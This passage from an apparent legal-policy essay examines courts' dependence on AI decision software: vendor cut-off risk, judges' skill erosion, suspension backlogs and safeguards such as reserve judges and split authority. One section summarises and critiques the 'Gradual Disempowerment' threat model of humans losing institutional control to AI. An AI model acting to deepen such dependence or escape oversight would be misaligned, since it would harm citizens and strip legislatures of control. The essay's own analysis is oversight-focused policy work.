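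Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, uses the International Criminal Court as a warning. The United States imposed sanctions on the court in February 2025, and the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft account. Microsoft disputes that it independently decided to suspend the account. Whoever was responsible, an international court depended for its daily work on a company that had to obey the US government.

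Germany's dependence on Microsoft is growing. Huck reports that the federal government's spending on the company rose from €198 million in 2023 to €481.4 million in 2025. Much of this presumably pays for ordinary office software, so it measures dependence in general rather than on AI. The US CLOUD Act also obliges American providers to hand over data they control when the US government demands it, even if the data are stored in Europe.

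Huck concludes that a state's AI-supported decisions are lawful only if the state controls its own infrastructure. This goes too far as a general rule. If a foreign government can read a file, that is a serious breach of confidentiality, but the ruling may still be correct and a court can still review it. A foreign company's power to cut off the service is more dangerous, because a state that needs the company's cooperation to keep its courts running does not fully govern them.

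### Lost staff, lost skills and larger caseloads

A statute may let parliament withdraw a system at any time, but somebody then has to decide the cases, and the people who used to do so may have left. Caputo observes that the US federal government is adopting AI just as it shrinks its expert workforce through large staff cuts and rules that make career officials easier to dismiss.

The judges who remain may have forgotten how to do the work. Direct evidence about judges is lacking, but accounting is a fairly close comparison because it also involves applying rules to files. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) examines an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. Neither the accountants nor their managers had fully realised how much skill had been lost until the firm stopped using the software and the accountants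 struggled to do the tasks themselves.

That is only one firm, but a study of doctors suggests the same. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI assistance at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The patients were not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, and the two periods were only three months each. If judgment about evidence declines even half as fast, a court could not rely on judges who had supervised software for five years.

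Caseloads can grow too. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that after Shenzhen introduced its system, judges in civil and commercial cases closed an average of 49 cases a month, up from 33 a year earlier. These are promotional figures for the first three months, and they count closed cases rather than new ones. But if filings also rose to 49 a month and the judges later had to return to closing 33, about a third of the cases would be left unresolved. German passenger claims show that filings can grow when software makes it easier to sue.

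### Six months without the software

Suppose a court system receives 500,000 small claims a year. Software decides 90% of them, and the state keeps enough judges to decide the other 50,000. Auditors find a serious fault in the software, and parliament suspends it for six months.

During that time, 250,000 claims arrive and the judges decide 25,000, which leaves a backlog of 225,000. If engineers repair the fault and the law allows it, the software could clear the backlog in a few days. If the fault means the claimants in the backlog need a human decision, the judges would take four and a half years to clear it, provided the software handled every new claim in the meantime.

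With *N* cases a year, a reserve able to decide a share *r* of them, and a suspension of *t* years, the backlog is *N*(1 − *r*)*t*. The reserve decides *rN* cases a year, so it needs (1 − *r*)*t*/*r* years to clear it. A larger reserve shortens this time much more than it reduces the backlog:

| Share of cases that humans can decide | Backlog after six months | Time for the same judges to clear it |
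| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 225,000 | 4.5 years |
| 25% | 187,500 | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 125,000 | 6 months |

If a judge spends 40 minutes on each case and works 220 seven-hour days a year, a 10% reserve requires about 22 judges and a 50% reserve about 108. Clearing the backlog within a year would take about 97 judges, so a state with a 10% reserve would need to find 75 more at short notice.

These figures show why a formal power to revoke may go unused. If the software gets 3% of cases wrong, keeping it for another six months causes about 6,750 wrong decisions among the 225,000 cases it would handle, while suspending it makes everyone in those cases wait. A minister acting in good faith might well leave a faulty system running, and the supplier would know this when it negotiated the next contract.

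The 10% reserve is still useful if the court can sort its cases. It could decide every eviction on time if evictions made up less than a tenth of the claims. A legislature should therefore base the size of the reserve on the number of cases that cannot wait.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), place this kind of dependence in a much larger argument. They think humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI rebelling or any sudden seizure of power. As the argument applies to states and law, it runs roughly as follows:

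1. States serve their citizens partly because of elections and rights, and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
2. People in these roles can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a government can do.
3. AI could take over much of this work, so the state would need its citizens less and their refusal would matter less.
4. Laws written and applied by machines could also become too complex for people to understand or challenge.
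5. Companies and governments that keep humans in these roles fall behind those that do not, so each replacement seems reasonable when it happens.

The changes reinforce one another. If people lose economic power, for example, they find it harder to influence the laws that might have protected it.

Courts fit the second step well. When Estonia's judges refused to process payment orders for payday loans, that alone stopped the procedure. In a system without judges, someone outside it would have to notice the problem and persuade parliament to act.

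One objection is that states already protect many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Supporters of the argument can answer that these people have working relatives and vote alongside workers, so their position might change if hardly anyone's work were needed. Norway is a better counterexample because it remains a democracy even though its large oil income makes the government less dependent on taxing wages. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions have to come first.

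The competitive pressure in the fifth step is also weaker for courts than for companies. A debtor cannot take her case to a state with faster courts, so a parliament can choose to keep human judges even if they are slower. Backlogs and budgets still push toward delegation, but voters can decide to pay for human judges.

Caputo gives a reason to doubt the fourth step. He argues that AI could make government easier to oversee, because courts, Congress and the public could use it to ask questions about large records and find the assumptions behind a decision. This is plausible, but overseers who cannot check the AI's answers would just depend on another system.

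*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives rather than from a measured trend, and nobody can yet say how likely its worst outcome is. The early part of the argument is enough to concern a legislature, because dependence on a court system's software would be a problem even if nothing worse followed.

### Keeping a way back

The best protection is to reserve a share of cases for human judges who decide them without the software. If a lottery picks most of these cases, the judges stay familiar with ordinary work and their rulings provide a standard for testing the software. But some people will then wait months for a decision that their neighbours receive in a day. The court could let people with urgent cases switch to the software, although this would make the comparison less exact.

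A reserve that exists only in a staffing plan may fail when the court needs it. The court could test it by switching the software off for one week a year. In the example, about 9,600 claims would arrive that week and the judges would decide about 960, leaving some 8,650 for the software to clear afterwards. The test would show whether judges can still open the files, whether the old forms match current law and who decides which cases go first. A week would be too short to show how staff would cope without the software for six months.

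Using several suppliers would reduce the power of any one of them, but only if their products are independent. Two companies may sell systems built on the same model, so both systems would fail if the model did. Independent models, however, might give different results to two tenants with the same facts. A court could avoid this by letting one system decide while a second runs in shadow mode, ready to take over.

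Public ownership solves the problem of price and makes it harder for a foreign company to cut off the service. Huck reports that Germany's federal and state governments agreed in March 2026 to build a common platform, the Germany Stack, which gives priority to open-source and European products, but no authority has to use it. A court can also run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers, where nobody else can change or withdraw its copy. The court would still need people who understand the model. According to Yicai, Shenzhen's court seconded 11 judges full-time to develop its system with a private company, which is a sensible way to keep some of that knowledge in the court.

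But public ownership can increase the threat to courts' independence. A ministry that owns the model, runs the computers and writes the instructions has more control over rulings than any supplier does. In China, for example, the alerts to court leaders came from within the state.

Splitting the power to change the system deals with this more directly. The legislature could authorise the task and change the law, while the judicial council approved each model version and set of instructions. A ministry could maintain the computers without being able to alter the model or its instructions. An independent auditor would test every version and publish the results.

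Such an auditor needs protection from dismissal, which is now hard to provide in the US executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo recounts. Congress would probably have to place the auditor in the legislative or judicial branch.

Stopping a system should require fewer approvals than changing it, because a fault may harm thousands of people a week. But a government could abuse this power by suspending software whose rulings it disliked and leaving the courts with a backlog they could not clear. A suspension should lapse after a few weeks unless the judicial council confirms it, and the law should make money for extra judges available on the day the suspension begins.
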